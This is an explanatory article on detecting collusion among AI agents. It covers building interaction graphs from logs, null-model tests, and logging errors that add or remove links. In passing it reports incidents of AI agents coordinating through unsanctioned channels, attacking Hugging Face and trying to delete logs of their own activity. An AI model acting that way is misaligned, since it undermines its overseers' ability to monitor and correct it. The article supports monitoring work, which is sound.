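# Testing interaction graphs of AI agents against null models before inferring collusion

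## What an interaction graph of AI agents is, and what it is asked to prove

An AI agent is a system, usually built on a language model, that takes actions such as browsing, editing or messaging with little step-by-step human direction. When many agents run side by side, the software around them usually keeps a log of what each agent did and when. An interaction graph shows this log as a network in which the nodes are agents. A link (or edge) joins two agents if the log shows a message between them, a page they both opened or actions they took at the same moment. People who suspect agents of working together against their developers' wishes often start from such a graph and ask whether its links go beyond what chance would produce.

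Here is a log for six made-up agents, A to F, each answering its own research question from the same small website.

| Time | Agent | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 09:00:02 | A | opens Index |
| 09:00:05 | B | opens Index |
| 09:01:10 | C | opens Index |
| 09:01:40 | C | opens Formats |
| 09:02:15 | D | opens Index |
| 09:02:50 | C | messages D that Formats is out of date |
| 09:03:20 | D | opens Pricing |
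| 09:04:00 | A | opens Archive |
| 09:04:09 | B | opens Archive |
| 09:05:30 | E | opens Index |
| 09:06:10 | E | opens Licences |
| 09:07:00 | F | opens Index |
| 09:07:45 | F | opens Contacts |

If an investigator links every pair of agents that opened the same page, the graph is useless, because all six agents opened Index and so all fifteen possible pairs are linked. Index is a hub item, meaning a page, tool or task that a large share of the agents use. Without Index, the only link is between A and B, which both opened Archive. If the investigator instead links agents that opened the same page within ten seconds of each other, A and B are again the only linked pair, but the link is now based on two events (three seconds apart on Index and nine on Archive). A graph of messages has a different link, a single arrow from C to D.

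A and B never exchange a message in this log. Their link records co-occurrence, meaning that two agents appeared on the same page, tool or task, or in the same period, whether or not anything passed between them. *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior* (Mannocci, Mazza and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on social media accounts, uses "interaction network" only for direct contact. It calls a graph of accounts that do the same thing to the same content a "coordination network", and notes that such a graph can link accounts that never deal with each other. This makes it useful for detecting accounts that hide their connection. The name is slightly misleading, though, because such a link shows only similar behaviour, and coordination is what the investigator is trying to establish. The term "interaction graph" covers both direct contact and co-occurrence.

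Some researchers draw these graphs only to describe a platform. In *Let There Be Claws* (2026), Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues drew two graphs of Moltbook, a Reddit-like forum for AI agents. One links agents that posted in the same sub-forum, and the other links commenters to the authors they commented on. The paper avoids claims about "provenance, belief, or intent". *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026) compares the forum's graph with what one would expect given only each node's degree (its number of links).

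Incident investigators have a more pressing need for graphs because their logs are so large. After OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Redwood Research found that roughly 1,200 agents that should have worked in isolation had sent over 70,000 messages and files through an unsanctioned message board. A graph is one way to narrow a log of that size to the pairs of agents worth reading about. In *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents*, Murtuza (2026) built a graph from the public log of a different incident, in which agents used a little-visited German wiki as a message board (Fortune, 2026).

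Designers of defences often have the graph before they have any log. *INFA-Guard* (2026) defines a multi-agent system as a graph with a directed link wherever one agent can send messages to another, so nobody has to infer the links. *PropGuard* (2026) describes recent work that searches such graphs for anomalies to find malicious agents. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) proposes watching the interaction graph of a large agent population for sub-graphs that may be "solidifying into an intelligence core", and checking for sudden jumps in what the collective can do.

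### What a null model adds

To judge whether one shared page besides Index is a lot for A and B, the investigator needs a null model, which is a rule for generating randomised data that keeps chosen features of the real data and scrambles the rest. Silva, Pote and colleagues (2026) give one of the simplest in *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior*. The investigator writes the log as two columns, accounts and items, and shuffles only the item column. Each account keeps its level of activity and each item keeps its popularity, but the pairing of accounts with items becomes random. The shuffle has to preserve popularity because, as they note, it isn't surprising when two accounts reshare the same very popular content.

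With six agents, one can work out the shuffle by hand. If the shuffle also never gives an agent the same page twice, each agent must get one of the six visits to Index. A and B therefore share Index in every shuffle, so sharing it doesn't make their overlap unusual. The other six visits also go one to each agent, and two of them are to Archive. Those two are equally likely to go to any of the fifteen pairs of agents, so A and B match their observed overlap in one shuffle out of fifteen. The p-value, which is the probability that the null model gives a result at least as extreme as the one observed, is therefore 1/15, or about 0.067.

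Nobody can list every shuffle of a real log. The investigator instead runs some large number N of them, counts the number r in which the pair's overlap is at least as large as the observed one, and takes

p = (r + 1) / (N + 1).

The added ones keep the estimate from ever reaching zero.

That 1/15 is valid only if the investigator had a reason to name A and B beforehand. Two visits to Archive by different agents always make some pair, so an investigator who looks for a pair first and then tests it will find one just as striking in every shuffled log. Larger populations produce many such pairs. A hundred agents make 4,950 pairs, and with a cutoff at p = 0.01, about fifty would pass the test even if every agent worked alone and the null model were exactly right. Those fifty would all be false positives.

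A large p-value does not rule out collusion either. This log is too short for any pair to have a p-value below 1/15, whatever A and B did.

The analysis so far has not used the clock times. To test those, the investigator needs a null model that keeps every page visit but redraws its time. *Statistical Detectability of Coordination* (Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä, 2026) lists ordinary reasons for accounts to act at the same moment: they react to the same trending topic, follow their own daily rhythms, or are very active. Which of these count as chance depends on how the null model redraws the times. One of the paper's null models draws each action from the hours when that account is normally active, so two accounts don't look suspicious just because both work in the mornings. Another draws from the times at which all accounts used the item, so a rush onto a trending post also counts as chance.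 The same nine-second gap could therefore be very unlikely under one null model and unremarkable under another. A p-value means very little unless the reader knows which null model produced it, and Mannocci and colleagues complain that research on coordinated accounts still lacks well-defined null models.

### Five claims of rising strength

Suppose the log were much longer, and A and B shared so many rare pages that their p-value was one in a million. Their link would then be validated, meaning that it was stronger than the chosen null model would plausibly produce. People usually want to claim much more than that about a pair of agents, so it helps to list the possible claims in order.

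1. A and B overlap more than a stated null model would produce.
2. What A does and what B does are statistically dependent.
3. They are dependent because information passes between them, and not because a common cause acts on both.
4. A and B use that information to pursue a joint result.
5. Their developers did not intend that result.

A null-model test directly addresses the claim of excess overlap. It does not reach any of the others unaided.

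Two agents' actions are statistically dependent if A's action changes the odds of B's action after accounting for each agent's habits. If A and B both open Archive on every job, a shuffle that spreads the visits to Archive over all six agents will make their overlap look extraordinary. Yet their visits are independent, because B's habit already predicts B's visit and knowing that A visited today doesn't improve the forecast. Silva and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own method. Their null model leaves out topics and communities, so overlap that the test finds significant may reflect shared interests.

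To infer dependence from an excess, the investigator needs grounds for believing that the null model describes agents that act independently. One check is to run the test on pairs that certainly did not coordinate. The null model is calibrated if their p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the p-values bunch near zero, the test is flagging innocent pairs, and its result for A and B deserves little trust.

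Even real dependence can have an innocent explanation, which is unusually hard to rule out with AI agents. Suppose a scheduler starts A and B at nine o'clock with the same prompt. Both go to Archive on days when the prompt mentions old records, and neither does on other days. A's visits then predict B's very well, although nothing has passed between them. The scheduler and the prompt are examples of shared infrastructure, which is anything common to several agents that can make them behave alike, such as a model, operator, feed or server. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) describes distinguishing coordination from correlation as the fundamental challenge in monitoring AI agents, and warns that shared training data, similar architectures and common features of the environment can all produce spurious signs of coordination.

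A message would be evidence that information passed if its content turned up in B's next action, and so would a page that A wrote and B then read. An experiment would be better evidence. Idowu and colleagues suggest replaying an episode under altered conditions and checking whether the pattern persists when communication is disturbed or removed. If A and B still arrive at Archive together with no channel between them, the channel did not cause them to do so.

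The absence of messages doesn't rule out collusion. Firms can collude tacitly by watching and matching each other's moves, and Idowu and colleagues cite simulated pricing agents that learned to hold prices above the competitive level without explicit communication. An agent that watches a rival's price also receives information, but a graph built only from messages would have no link for it.

One agent's message can change what another does without the two coordinating. In the example, C tells D that Formats is out of date, and D opens Pricing instead. Even if the message changed what D did, each agent is still answering its own question. Coordination here means that agents adjust their actions to one another towards a joint result, whether or not anyone permitted it. Evidence for that has to go beyond the fact that a message had an effect. It could include what the messages say, a division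 of work that makes sense only for a group, or an agent giving up part of its own score to help another. For social media accounts, Mannocci and colleagues break coordination down into actors, actions and intent, and add that the observer typically doesn't know the intent and has to infer it from the visible actions.

Finally, whether the developers intended the result is a fact about the developers, and establishing it requires the agents' instructions and permissions and some idea of what the task was for. *Colosseum* (2026), a framework for auditing groups of agents, treats collusion as a measurable deviation from the objective that the whole system should serve. This works only where somebody has written that objective down. The "result" also has to include how the agents reached it, since an examiner who wants right answers does not want copied ones. The Nightingale Collective, the independent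 researchers who documented the wiki incident, included this in their definition. Murtuza quotes them as saying that the agents worked together to get ahead in their task "in a way their developers did not intend". Collusion, then, is coordination that gains an advantage in a way the developers or operators did not intend.

### Why the graph does not show which cooperation is welcome

Idowu and colleagues define collusion as undesired cooperative behaviour, and *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) likewise treats it as undesirable cooperation. Both definitions distinguish collusion from other cooperation by whether it is wanted, which a link between two nodes does not record.

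Idowu and colleagues classified the measures that human institutions use against collusion (sanctions, leniency for those who confess, monitoring and auditing, market design, governance) and asked how each might apply to AI. Monitoring seems to carry over well, because agents leave rich records of messages, actions and tool calls. But cartel investigators can hope to find minutes of a meeting or an explicit agreement, whereas agents may drift into a collusive pattern without leaving such evidence. A monitor can then be so strict that it penalises useful teamwork or so lax that it misses harm, and the right threshold depends on the setting. Idowu and colleagues call this the boundary problem. They suggest that monitors may need a baseline of competitive behaviour for each domain instead of one universal threshold, but they concede that nobody may have such a baseline for new uses of AI. Authorities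 that police human markets have long worked with a similar limit. They use statistical screens of prices and bids to raise red flags, and carry out a deeper forensic review when the flags are serious enough.

Permitted and forbidden coordination can produce the same interaction graph. In one case, an operator has told agents A and B to split a literature search. In another, A and B are taking the same test and should be working alone. The logs, graphs and p-values could be identical in both cases. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, 2026) deliberately tests such a contrast by giving some honest groups of agents the same kind of private channel as groups told to collude, so that the groups differ in motive but share the same kind of channel. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, written by Anderson for the Cooperative AI Foundation, describes two recent incidents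 as "unsanctioned coordination" because the agents should have been acting independently. It also links the behaviour to training that teaches agents to work in teams under an orchestrator. If that is right, developers are deliberately training much of the ability they worry about, because they want agents to use it in other settings.

The blog post *Collusion is just cooperation that you don't like* concludes that no definition of collusion will avoid human judgement about which cooperation is good. In its example, an untrusted agent tries to hack a data centre, and a monitoring model catches it and tells the human auditors, who shut the agent down. From the agent's point of view, the monitor and the auditors have colluded.

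One reader objected that the dictionary definition of collusion, a secret agreement, is good enough. The reply was that the agents in the Hugging Face incident had only rarely seemed motivated to hide from humans, and people called it collusion anyway. Another reader was unconvinced, because some of those agents had tried to delete logs of their own activity. An advantage of testing for secrecy is that what the agents disclosed to their overseers is at least partly on record, while the developers may never have written down what they would have wanted. But an investigator would have to look for that record outside the graph, because the link between A and B is the same whether or not their operator was reading their messages.

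## How a log becomes a graph, and where logging errors add or remove links

The log of agents A to F was easy to turn into a graph because every agent had one name, every event had a correct time and nothing was missing. With a real log, the investigator has to decide what counts as one agent, which events to use, how close in time two events must be to count as related, how to turn shared items into links, how to weight each link and which links are too weak to keep. Each decision can add or remove thousands of links before anyone runs a test, and so can faults in the log.

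The usual method for turning a log into a graph comes from Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*. They developed it to find coordinated accounts on Twitter and showed that several earlier methods were special cases of it.

### Choosing the agents, the events and the window

"Agent" can mean a model, one running copy of it, a single conversation, or an account that several copies take turns using. The choice of what counts as a node should depend on the kind of collusion suspected. If the worry is that two copies of a model are sharing answers to a test, each copy needs its own node, because a graph with one node per model can't show a link between them.

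Logging standards don't settle what should count as a node. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, part of an open standard for recording what software does, has separate fields for an agent's ID, name and version and for the conversation. But it requires these fields only under conditions such as "if applicable" or "when available", and the conventions are still in development. Two copies started from one template could both appear in a log as "Math Tutor", with nothing to tell them apart. On Moltbook, the forum for AI agents, researchers use the account as the node. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) notes that the forum doesn't verify whether an AI or a human operates an account.

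Pacheco and colleagues choose the events by starting from a conjecture about suspicious behaviour and looking for traces it would leave. In five case studies, they linked Twitter accounts that took over each other's handles, posted the same images, used the same hashtags in the same order, retweeted the same messages or tweeted at the same times. They assume that genuine users are somewhat independent of each other, so they treat a surprising lack of independence as evidence of coordination. This assumption is much harder to justify for agents that are copies of one model.

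They also drop accounts with little activity, such as fewer than ten retweets. Otherwise, two accounts that each retweeted only one message, and happened to pick the same one, would look identical.

For timing, they divided time into 30-minute bins and linked accounts that tweeted in the same bins. Shorter bins would have produced far fewer matches and taken longer to compute, while day-long bins would have matched too many accounts by chance. Fixed bins can also separate tweets that are close together. Tweets at 10:29:59 and 10:30:01 fall into different bins, although they are two seconds apart, while tweets at 10:30:01 and 10:59:59 share one. A sliding window avoids this by measuring the gap between two events directly, but its width still matters, because doubling a short window roughly doubles the chance matches between two agents that act at random times.

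### Projection, weights and thresholds

The investigator now has a table of agents and the items they used. Projection turns it into an agent-to-agent graph by linking every two agents that share an item. An item used by m agents therefore produces m(m − 1)/2 links, one for each pair. A page with 3 visitors produces 3 links, a page with 30 produces 435, and a page with 300 produces 44,850.

Projection also creates many triangles in the graph, because any three visitors to the same page are all linked to one another. A projected graph will therefore seem to contain tight groups even if every agent browses alone.

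Weights can reduce the influence of popular items. Price and colleagues compare three weighting schemes. These are easy to try on the six-agent log, where A and B shared two pages, Index (six visitors) and Archive (two visitors), while every other pair shared only Index.

| Weight for sharing a page with m visitors | A and B | Any other pair |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1/(m − 1) | 1.2 | 0.2 |
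| 2/(m(m − 1)) | 1.07 | 0.07 |

With a weight of 1 per shared page, A and B have only twice the weight of a pair that shared just the front page. Dividing by m − 1 makes each page add a total weight of 1 to each of its visitors, however many there are, while the last scheme makes each page add a total weight of 1 to the whole graph. Price and colleagues use 1/(m − 1) because they found that the last scheme compressed the weights so much that sharing several sub-forums barely stood out.

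For retweets, Pacheco and colleagues used TF-IDF, a weighting from text search that multiplies the number of times an account used an item by a factor that shrinks as more accounts use the item. The factor is usually log(N/m), where N is the number of accounts and m is the number that used the item, so Index would get log(6/6) = 0 and drop out. They then compared accounts by cosine similarity, which is 1 if two accounts spread their weighted activity over items in the same proportions and 0 if they have no items in common.

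Finally, they kept only the heaviest 0.5% of links for retweets and timing, and the heaviest 1% for images. This kind of cutoff always keeps some links, whether or not anyone coordinated. For example, if a hundred agents all share at least one page, the graph has 4,950 links, and the 0.5% rule keeps about 25 of them.

Pacheco and colleagues checked some of their clusters by hand. Nearly all the accounts that had many retweets in common seemed to be coordinated. Precision was low when grouping accounts by timing, because many of the synchronised accounts were posting about something other than the cryptocurrency schemes under study. They also warned that share buttons on news sites can make unrelated accounts post identical messages. They proposed a shuffle to exclude links that arise by chance, much like the one Silva and colleagues published in 2026, but left it to future work.

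### Two graphs of one forum

Price and colleagues' graphs of Moltbook show how much depends on these choices. For the co-participation graph, they recorded which of 759 sub-forums each of 10,191 agents had posted in. The average agent had posted in only 1.18 of them, so the table had 12,039 entries, but its projection had 31,995,740 links. A single sub-forum with 8,000 posters would produce almost exactly that many (31,996,000), and the paper attributes the density to one "town square", the sub-forum called general. When the researchers left out every sub-forum with more than 100 members, 804 agents and 3,368 links remained.

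Their graph of who commented on whom covers the same twelve days and has 14,067 agents but only 109,032 links, fewer than 1% of which run in both directions. Two agents with a neighbour in common are also linked to each other 99% of the time in the co-participation graph, but only 2.6% of the time in the comment graph. An investigator who saw only the co-participation graph might conclude that Moltbook was one enormous clique, when most of its agents had just posted in the same large room.

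Price and colleagues weighted and filtered the graph and found a tight cluster of 14 accounts among the hundred best-connected agents. All 14 promoted the cryptocurrency Nano in a narrow set of sub-forums. The cluster seems worth a closer look, but the graph can't show whether the accounts were working together or just had similar instructions.

### Coordination episodes in MoltGraph

Mukherjee, Akcora and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *MoltGraph*, looked for coordination on Moltbook directly. Their dataset covers 30 days and contains 11,874 agents, 57,465 posts and 101,500 comments. By default, they count a coordination episode whenever at least five agents act on the same post or comment within ten minutes. They merge overlapping episodes, then link all the agents in each one.

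The paper reports 5,479 episodes on posts, with an average of 8.78 agents each. Compared with other posts from the same sub-forum and about the same time, the coordinated posts received 506% more engagement in their first five days and had 243% more exposure in periodic snapshots of the forum's feeds.

The paper doesn't compare the episodes with a chance baseline. Its control posts help estimate how much extra attention coordinated posts get, but not how often five agents would comment within ten minutes if they all acted alone. If 300 agents found a popular post independently, and a different one commented every two minutes for ten hours, every ten-minute stretch would contain five agents. The overlapping windows would merge into a single ten-hour episode, and projection would create all 44,850 possible links. Of the real episodes, 1.7% lasted a day or more.

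The engagement figure is also partly circular. Posts in the dataset average fewer than two comments, while a post needs five active agents to count as coordinated. Coordinated posts would therefore show much higher engagement even if the agents acted independently. The lift persisted, ranging from 352% to 506%, when Mukherjee and colleagues varied the definition between three and seven agents and between five and ten minutes. But every version selects posts for early activity, so the circularity remains.

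Mukherjee and colleagues draw on the forum's spam flags and on bursts of activity for their labels. They call these labels "weak" and "not adjudicated ground truth", and point out that harmless collective activity can look the same. Their agent-to-agent graph would do little to narrow a search, because 97% of its nodes belong to a single connected component and the average agent has about 50 links.

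### Wrong names

If one agent appears in the log under two names, the graph can gain a link between the agent and itself. This link may be one of the heaviest in the graph, because both names appear on the same tasks at the same times. Splitting an agent's activity between two names can also erase real links, since each name may then fall below the minimum for inclusion.

If several agents share a name, the links among them disappear, and their common node collects every link that any of them had with outsiders. For example, Price and colleagues' crawler recorded the author as "unknown" whenever Moltbook's API (the interface through which programs read the forum) returned no usable name, which happened for 16 posts and 2,842 comments. They excluded "unknown" from both graphs. If they had kept it, it might have looked like one of the forum's most active commenters.

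Linked agents may also have the same owner. Mukherjee and colleagues found 2,328 agents, about a fifth of their dataset, tied to the X account of Moltbook's creator, who they say had made many agents to maintain and test the site. No other X account had more than four. When they excluded activity linked to running the platform, the number of coordinated posts fell from 5,479 to 2,375, and the engagement lift fell from 506% to 365%. Whether links among one person's agents are errors depends on the question. They are real links between programs, but they would be misleading as evidence that independent parties were working together.

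### Wrong times

The machines that run agents don't keep exactly the same time. In an example from *Accurate Distributed Tracing for Large-Scale AI Infrastructure* (2026), machine A sends a message when its clock reads 1,000 microseconds. The message arrives 50 microseconds later, but machine B's clock is 250 microseconds slow and stamps the arrival at 800. According to the log, B received the message before A sent it. Ordinary network-synchronised timestamps include no estimate of their own error, so both look normal.

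Sharma, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Time, Causality, and Observability Failures in Distributed AI Inference Systems*, tested how large an offset must be to cause problems. They shifted the timestamps of a language model running as one stage of a pipeline spread over several machines. Shifts of up to 3 milliseconds caused no problems. At 5 milliseconds, the log began to show messages being received before they were sent, although the pipeline ran as fast as before and its output was still correct. The errors also changed during longer runs, probably because the clocks drifted, so a single correction at the start may not be enough. Before the researchers corrected the clocks, some were off by more than 600 milliseconds.

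A clock error of that size hardly matters with a ten-minute window. With a one-second window, it can remove real links between agents on different machines and create accidental ones. Agents on the same machine share the same clock error, so their links remain, and the graph may split into clusters by machine. The investigator should trust the log on which agent acted first only when the gap between the events is larger than the possible clock error.

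*Tracing and Metrics Design Patterns for Monitoring Cloud-native Applications* (2025) recommends giving each record the ID of its parent, the operation that caused it, so that the order of operations doesn't depend on the clocks. Some tools adjust the times instead. Jaeger, a program for viewing these records, can move an operation so that it fits inside its parent's time span. The records don't show how long the request and the response each took, so Jaeger assumes they took equal time and puts the operation in the middle. Reaction times measured from the adjusted display therefore partly reflect that assumption.

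Writing records in batches can cause much larger errors. OpenTelemetry's *Logs Data Model* distinguishes the time when an event occurred from the time when the collecting software observed it. The event time is optional. For log formats with room for only one timestamp, the document recommends using the event time if there is one and the observed time otherwise. Suppose event times are missing and a collector reads the waiting records every five minutes. Forty agents that acted during those five minutes will get almost the same timestamp, and a graph that links agents acting within a few seconds of each other will gain up to 780 false links. Agents that wake on a common schedule produce similar spikes, which are hard to distinguish from the effects of batching without event times.

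Mukherjee and colleagues avoided this fault. Their snapshots of the forum's feeds were more than ten hours apart on average, but they used the snapshots only to measure exposure and took the times of episodes from the comments.

### Repeated events

Crawlers often record the same event more than once. *Form Without Function* (2026), a study of 40 days of Moltbook, found 14,225 comments that overlapping passes of its crawler had collected two to four times. *Fast Response or Silence* (2026) used a public archive of the forum's first week, which had 226,173 rows for 223,317 different comments. Each comment has a unique ID, so the copies are easy to remove. Copies left in don't change the links in a graph that records only whether an agent used an item, but they increase link weights in a graph that counts uses, and they can lift an agent over an activity minimum.

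Retries are harder to deal with. An agent that requests a broken page five times generates five events with five IDs, and in a sense all of them are genuine. If a server fails, every agent waiting for it may retry at about the same moment, which creates links across the whole group.

Direct messages can be double-counted too. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes a logging layer that records a message once when an agent sends it and again when the recipient gets it. Adding up the records would count each message twice. Matching them is more useful, because a send record with no receipt record means that either the delivery failed or the log has a gap.

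### Missing events

In the simplest case, a log loses each event independently with probability r. A co-occurrence needs two events, one from each agent, and both survive with probability (1 − r)². If the log loses 10% of events, 81% of co-occurrences remain, and if it loses half, a quarter remain. A message stored as a single event survives with probability 1 − r, so random loss thins a co-occurrence graph faster than a message graph.

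Lost visits do more damage when a link requires a minimum number of shared pages. Suppose the minimum is five, and two agents share exactly five pages, each of which they opened once. The link survives only if all ten visits are logged, which at a 10% loss rate happens with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Repeat visits help, because an agent that opened a page n times is missing from the page's visitor list only if all n visits are lost. If both agents opened the page n times, the log still shows that they shared it with probability (1 − rⁿ)², where r is the loss rate.

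Many systems deliberately discard events by keeping only a sample of their traces, where a trace is the set of records that belong to one request. The common method is what OpenTelemetry calls head sampling, which decides as early as possible whether to keep a trace, without looking at all of it. With consistent sampling, different services make matching decisions about the same trace. In OpenTelemetry's example, one service keeps all its records, another keeps 1 in 10 and a third keeps 1 in 1,000, so 1 in 1,000 traces is complete. If the services decided independently, only 1 in 10,000 would be complete.

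A log that samples whole requests keeps or drops all the events in a request together. At a sampling rate of 10%, it keeps 10% of the co-occurrences between two agents working on the same request. It keeps only 1%, the square of the sampling rate, when the agents work on separate requests, because both requests must be sampled. Sampling therefore makes permitted teamwork within a request look ten times stronger, relative to contact between requests, than it was, and contact between requests may be what an investigator of collusion is looking for.

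Traces also break by accident. In *Backstitch*, Dang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied the services behind a large video platform. Each request carries an identifier that should pass from service to service, but custom queues and callbacks can drop it. The work still gets done, but the log records it as a new job with no parent. Of the 1,133 services in their snapshot, 673 were affected by at least one such break. If one agent handed work to another through a queue that dropped the identifier, the log would be missing the link between them, and the recipient would seem to have started on its own.

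A job without a parent does not always indicate a missing message. Of the 1,088 such jobs that Dang and colleagues inspected, 53.3% were legitimate background work or other jobs that nobody had requested or that developers had detached on purpose. Only 15.6% were requests that had lost their identifier, and the rest came from configuration problems and from the way the log represented certain helper programs. Copying the identifier across every handoff would add false links, because a batch that serves several requests has no single parent but would be assigned one. Dang and colleagues found the real breaks by replaying requests and watching which calls followed. Their repairs cut the break rate from 20.12% to 8.55% over 112 days. Graphs drawn from such logs at the beginning and end of that period could show a rise in communication even if the services' behavior had not changed. *Complexity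 at Scale* (2025), a study of services at Alibaba, likewise warns that missing data can make two call graphs look different when the actual calls were identical.

*ExecWeave* (2026) points out that a trace covers only the tools that developers have set up to produce records, and that it may record what an agent declared instead of what the computer did. The graph can therefore miss a link made through an unmonitored tool, or include a false one when an agent announces a message it never sends. Agents that wanted to avoid notice could also delete logs, as some in the Hugging Face incident tried to do.

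#### Losses that hit everyone at once

Independent losses don't make agents look coordinated. They multiply the number of recorded co-occurrences by (1 − r)², but they also multiply each agent's recorded activity by 1 − r, so the number expected by chance falls by the same factor of (1 − r)². An outage can make independent agents look coordinated. Suppose two independent agents each act in any given hour with probability p, and the log works for only a share u of the hours. Each agent then appears active in a share pu of all hours, so anyone who ignores the outage will expect both to appear active in a share p²u². Both are actually recorded as active in a share p²u, which is larger by a factor of 1/u.

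The archive used in *Fast Response or Silence* has a 41.7-hour gap in its comments. In a 168-hour week, this makes u about 0.75, so every pair of independent agents would look a third more synchronised than chance predicts. *Fast Response or Silence* avoids this problem by analysing the continuous stretches separately, but it does not establish whether the archive missed comments or agents wrote almost none. Price and colleagues collected their own data and also have no comments for 1 February, which falls inside the gap. This suggests that the forum caused the gap, not the archive.

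#### Crawls that see part of a platform

Researchers outside the company that runs a platform usually have to copy it page by page, and the share they collect varies widely. Moltbook's API returns about 100 comments per request, so long threads are the hardest to collect. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) found that the 0.49% of posts with at least 100 comments held roughly 62% of all comments, and it excluded these posts from its analyses of timing and thread structure. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* collected 92.8% of posts but 78.8% of comments. *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (2026) says the public archive's comment coverage should be treated as partial. *Behind the Prompt* (2026) has just over half of all posts from the first twelve days.

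| Dataset | Period in 2026 | Comments |
|---|---|---|
| Price and colleagues | 28 January to 8 February | 192,410 |
| *Behind the Prompt* | 28 January to 8 February | 3,882,705 |
| Mukherjee and colleagues | 28 January to 26 February | 101,500 |
| *Form Without Function* | 27 January to 9 March | 6,691,460 |

Price and colleagues have a twentieth as many comments as *Behind the Prompt* for the same twelve days, partly because they collected only top-level comments and at most 100 per post. Mukherjee and colleagues stored 2,489 comments for their most discussed post but list its total as 126,454, more than the number of comments in their entire dataset.

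A cap on thread length mainly removes links, and popular posts lose the most. If 300 agents comment once each on a post and the crawler collects only 100 of those comments, the post produces 4,950 co-occurrence links instead of 44,850. Losing those links may matter little, since they carry little information. In a graph of who comments on whom, however, the cap removes direct contacts, including replies that would have made some links reciprocal. Price and colleagues therefore treat their figure for reciprocated links as a lower bound.

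### What happens when an investigator shuffles a faulty log

Shuffling the log to build a null model accounts for logging errors only in the features that the shuffle keeps, because those errors affect the real and shuffled logs alike. If an error has changed how agents pair up with items or times, the shuffle scrambles the resulting pattern, and the real log then seems to contain something that chance can't explain.

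Random loss of log entries is fairly harmless under the two-column shuffle of accounts and items, because every shuffled log has the same reduced totals for each agent and item as the real log. The test misses more real links but doesn't produce many extra false ones. Logging one agent under two names is much worse. The shuffle assigns items to the two names independently, whereas in the real log they repeatedly share items. The smallest p-value in the whole graph may then belong to a link between two names for the same agent.

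Retries can create a false link or hide a real one. Suppose A and B each try the same broken page five times. If the investigator measures overlap by multiplying their visit counts on each page and adding the products, the real log gives 5 × 5 = 25. A shuffle scatters the ten visits over many pages and will usually give far less, so the pair looks suspicious. If the investigator instead counts the different pages they share, the real log gives 1, but a shuffle can assign each agent up to five different pages. That gives them more chances to overlap than they really had, so a genuine link could look ordinary.

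With batch-written timestamps, the result depends on how the null model redraws the times. If it shuffles the recorded timestamps among all events, the artificial spikes remain in every shuffled log and mostly count as chance. If it spreads the events evenly over the day, the spikes disappear from the redrawn logs, and whole groups of agents in the real log look synchronised by comparison. Shuffling can also fail if one collector writes on the hour and another writes two minutes later. Shuffling across both separates agents from their collector's write times, so agents that share a collector will seem to act together. To avoid this, the investigator would have to shuffle within each collector's records. The equivalent precaution for an outage is to redraw times only from the hours when the log was working.

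Preparing the data can also introduce faults. The public data from the wiki incident had faults in joining, filtering and date parsing. An analyst can test how much a suspected fault matters by adding it to the log of simulated agents that act independently and checking whether the null model is still calibrated.

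## Testing shared pages, tools and tasks against chance

Suppose one agent opened d₁ of a website's N pages, another opened d₂, and they have x pages in common. Whether x is surprisingly large depends on which features of the log the null model keeps. Researchers mostly use four null models, which *Meta-validation of bipartite network projections* (Cimini, Carra and colleagues, 2021) classifies by two choices. A model can keep only the number of pages each agent opened, or also the number of visitors each page had. It can keep these totals exactly in every randomised table, or only on average.

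| | Keeps agents' totals | Keeps agents' and pages' totals |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly | Hypergeometric test | Curveball shuffle |
| On average | Bipartite partial configuration model (BiPCM) | Bipartite configuration model (BiCM) |

All four work on a yes-or-no table, so an agent that opened a page fifty times counts the same as one that opened it once. "Bipartite" means that the table has two kinds of node, here agents and pages, though the pages could also be tools or tasks.

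### The four null models

The hypergeometric test treats each agent as drawing its pages from a hat that contains every page once. If the first agent has drawn d₁ pages and the second draws d₂, the probability that they have exactly x in common is

P(X = x) = C(d₁, x) · C(N − d₁, d₂ − x) / C(N, d₂),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The p-value is the sum of these probabilities for the observed overlap and every larger one. The expected overlap is d₁d₂/N. Tumminello, Miccichè and colleagues (2010), in *Statistically validated networks in bipartite complex systems*, used this test to validate links in projected graphs. It is quick and exact, but it gives an obscure page the same chance of a visit as the front page.

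The BiPCM replaces the hat with coin tosses. An agent that opened d pages in the real log now opens each page independently with probability d/N. Two agents both open a given page with probability q = d₁d₂/N², so their overlap has a binomial distribution:

P(X = x) = C(N, x) · qˣ · (1 − q)ᴺ⁻ˣ.

The expected overlap is again d₁d₂/N, but the overlaps vary more because an agent that opened 20 pages in the real log might open 15 in one randomised table and 26 in another.

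The BiCM also takes account of page popularity. It assigns each agent i a number aᵢ and each page k a number bₖ, and the agent opens the page with probability

pᵢₖ = aᵢbₖ / (1 + aᵢbₖ).

A computer finds the values of a and b for which every agent's expected number of pages, and every page's expected number of visitors, equals the real total. This model has the highest entropy of all models with those averages, which means roughly that it builds in no other pattern. Two agents both open page k with probability p₁ₖp₂ₖ, so their expected overlap is the sum of p₁ₖp₂ₖ over all pages. The overlap follows a Poisson-binomial distribution, which describes the number of heads from tossing coins that each have a different bias. This distribution has no simple formula, but a computer can calculate it without shuffling. *Involvement drives complexity of language in online debates* (2025) applies this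 method to pairs of influencers.

The last model keeps every total exactly, but nobody has found a formula for the overlaps it produces, so the investigator has to shuffle the table many times and count the overlaps each time. The Curveball algorithm shuffles the table through trades between agents. Suppose one agent opened pages P, Q, R and S, and another opened R, S and T. Both keep R and S. The algorithm pools the other three pages and deals them out again at random, two to the first agent and one to the second. This leaves the number of pages per agent and the number of visitors per page unchanged. After enough trades between randomly chosen pairs of agents, the table is a random draw from all the tables with the same totals.

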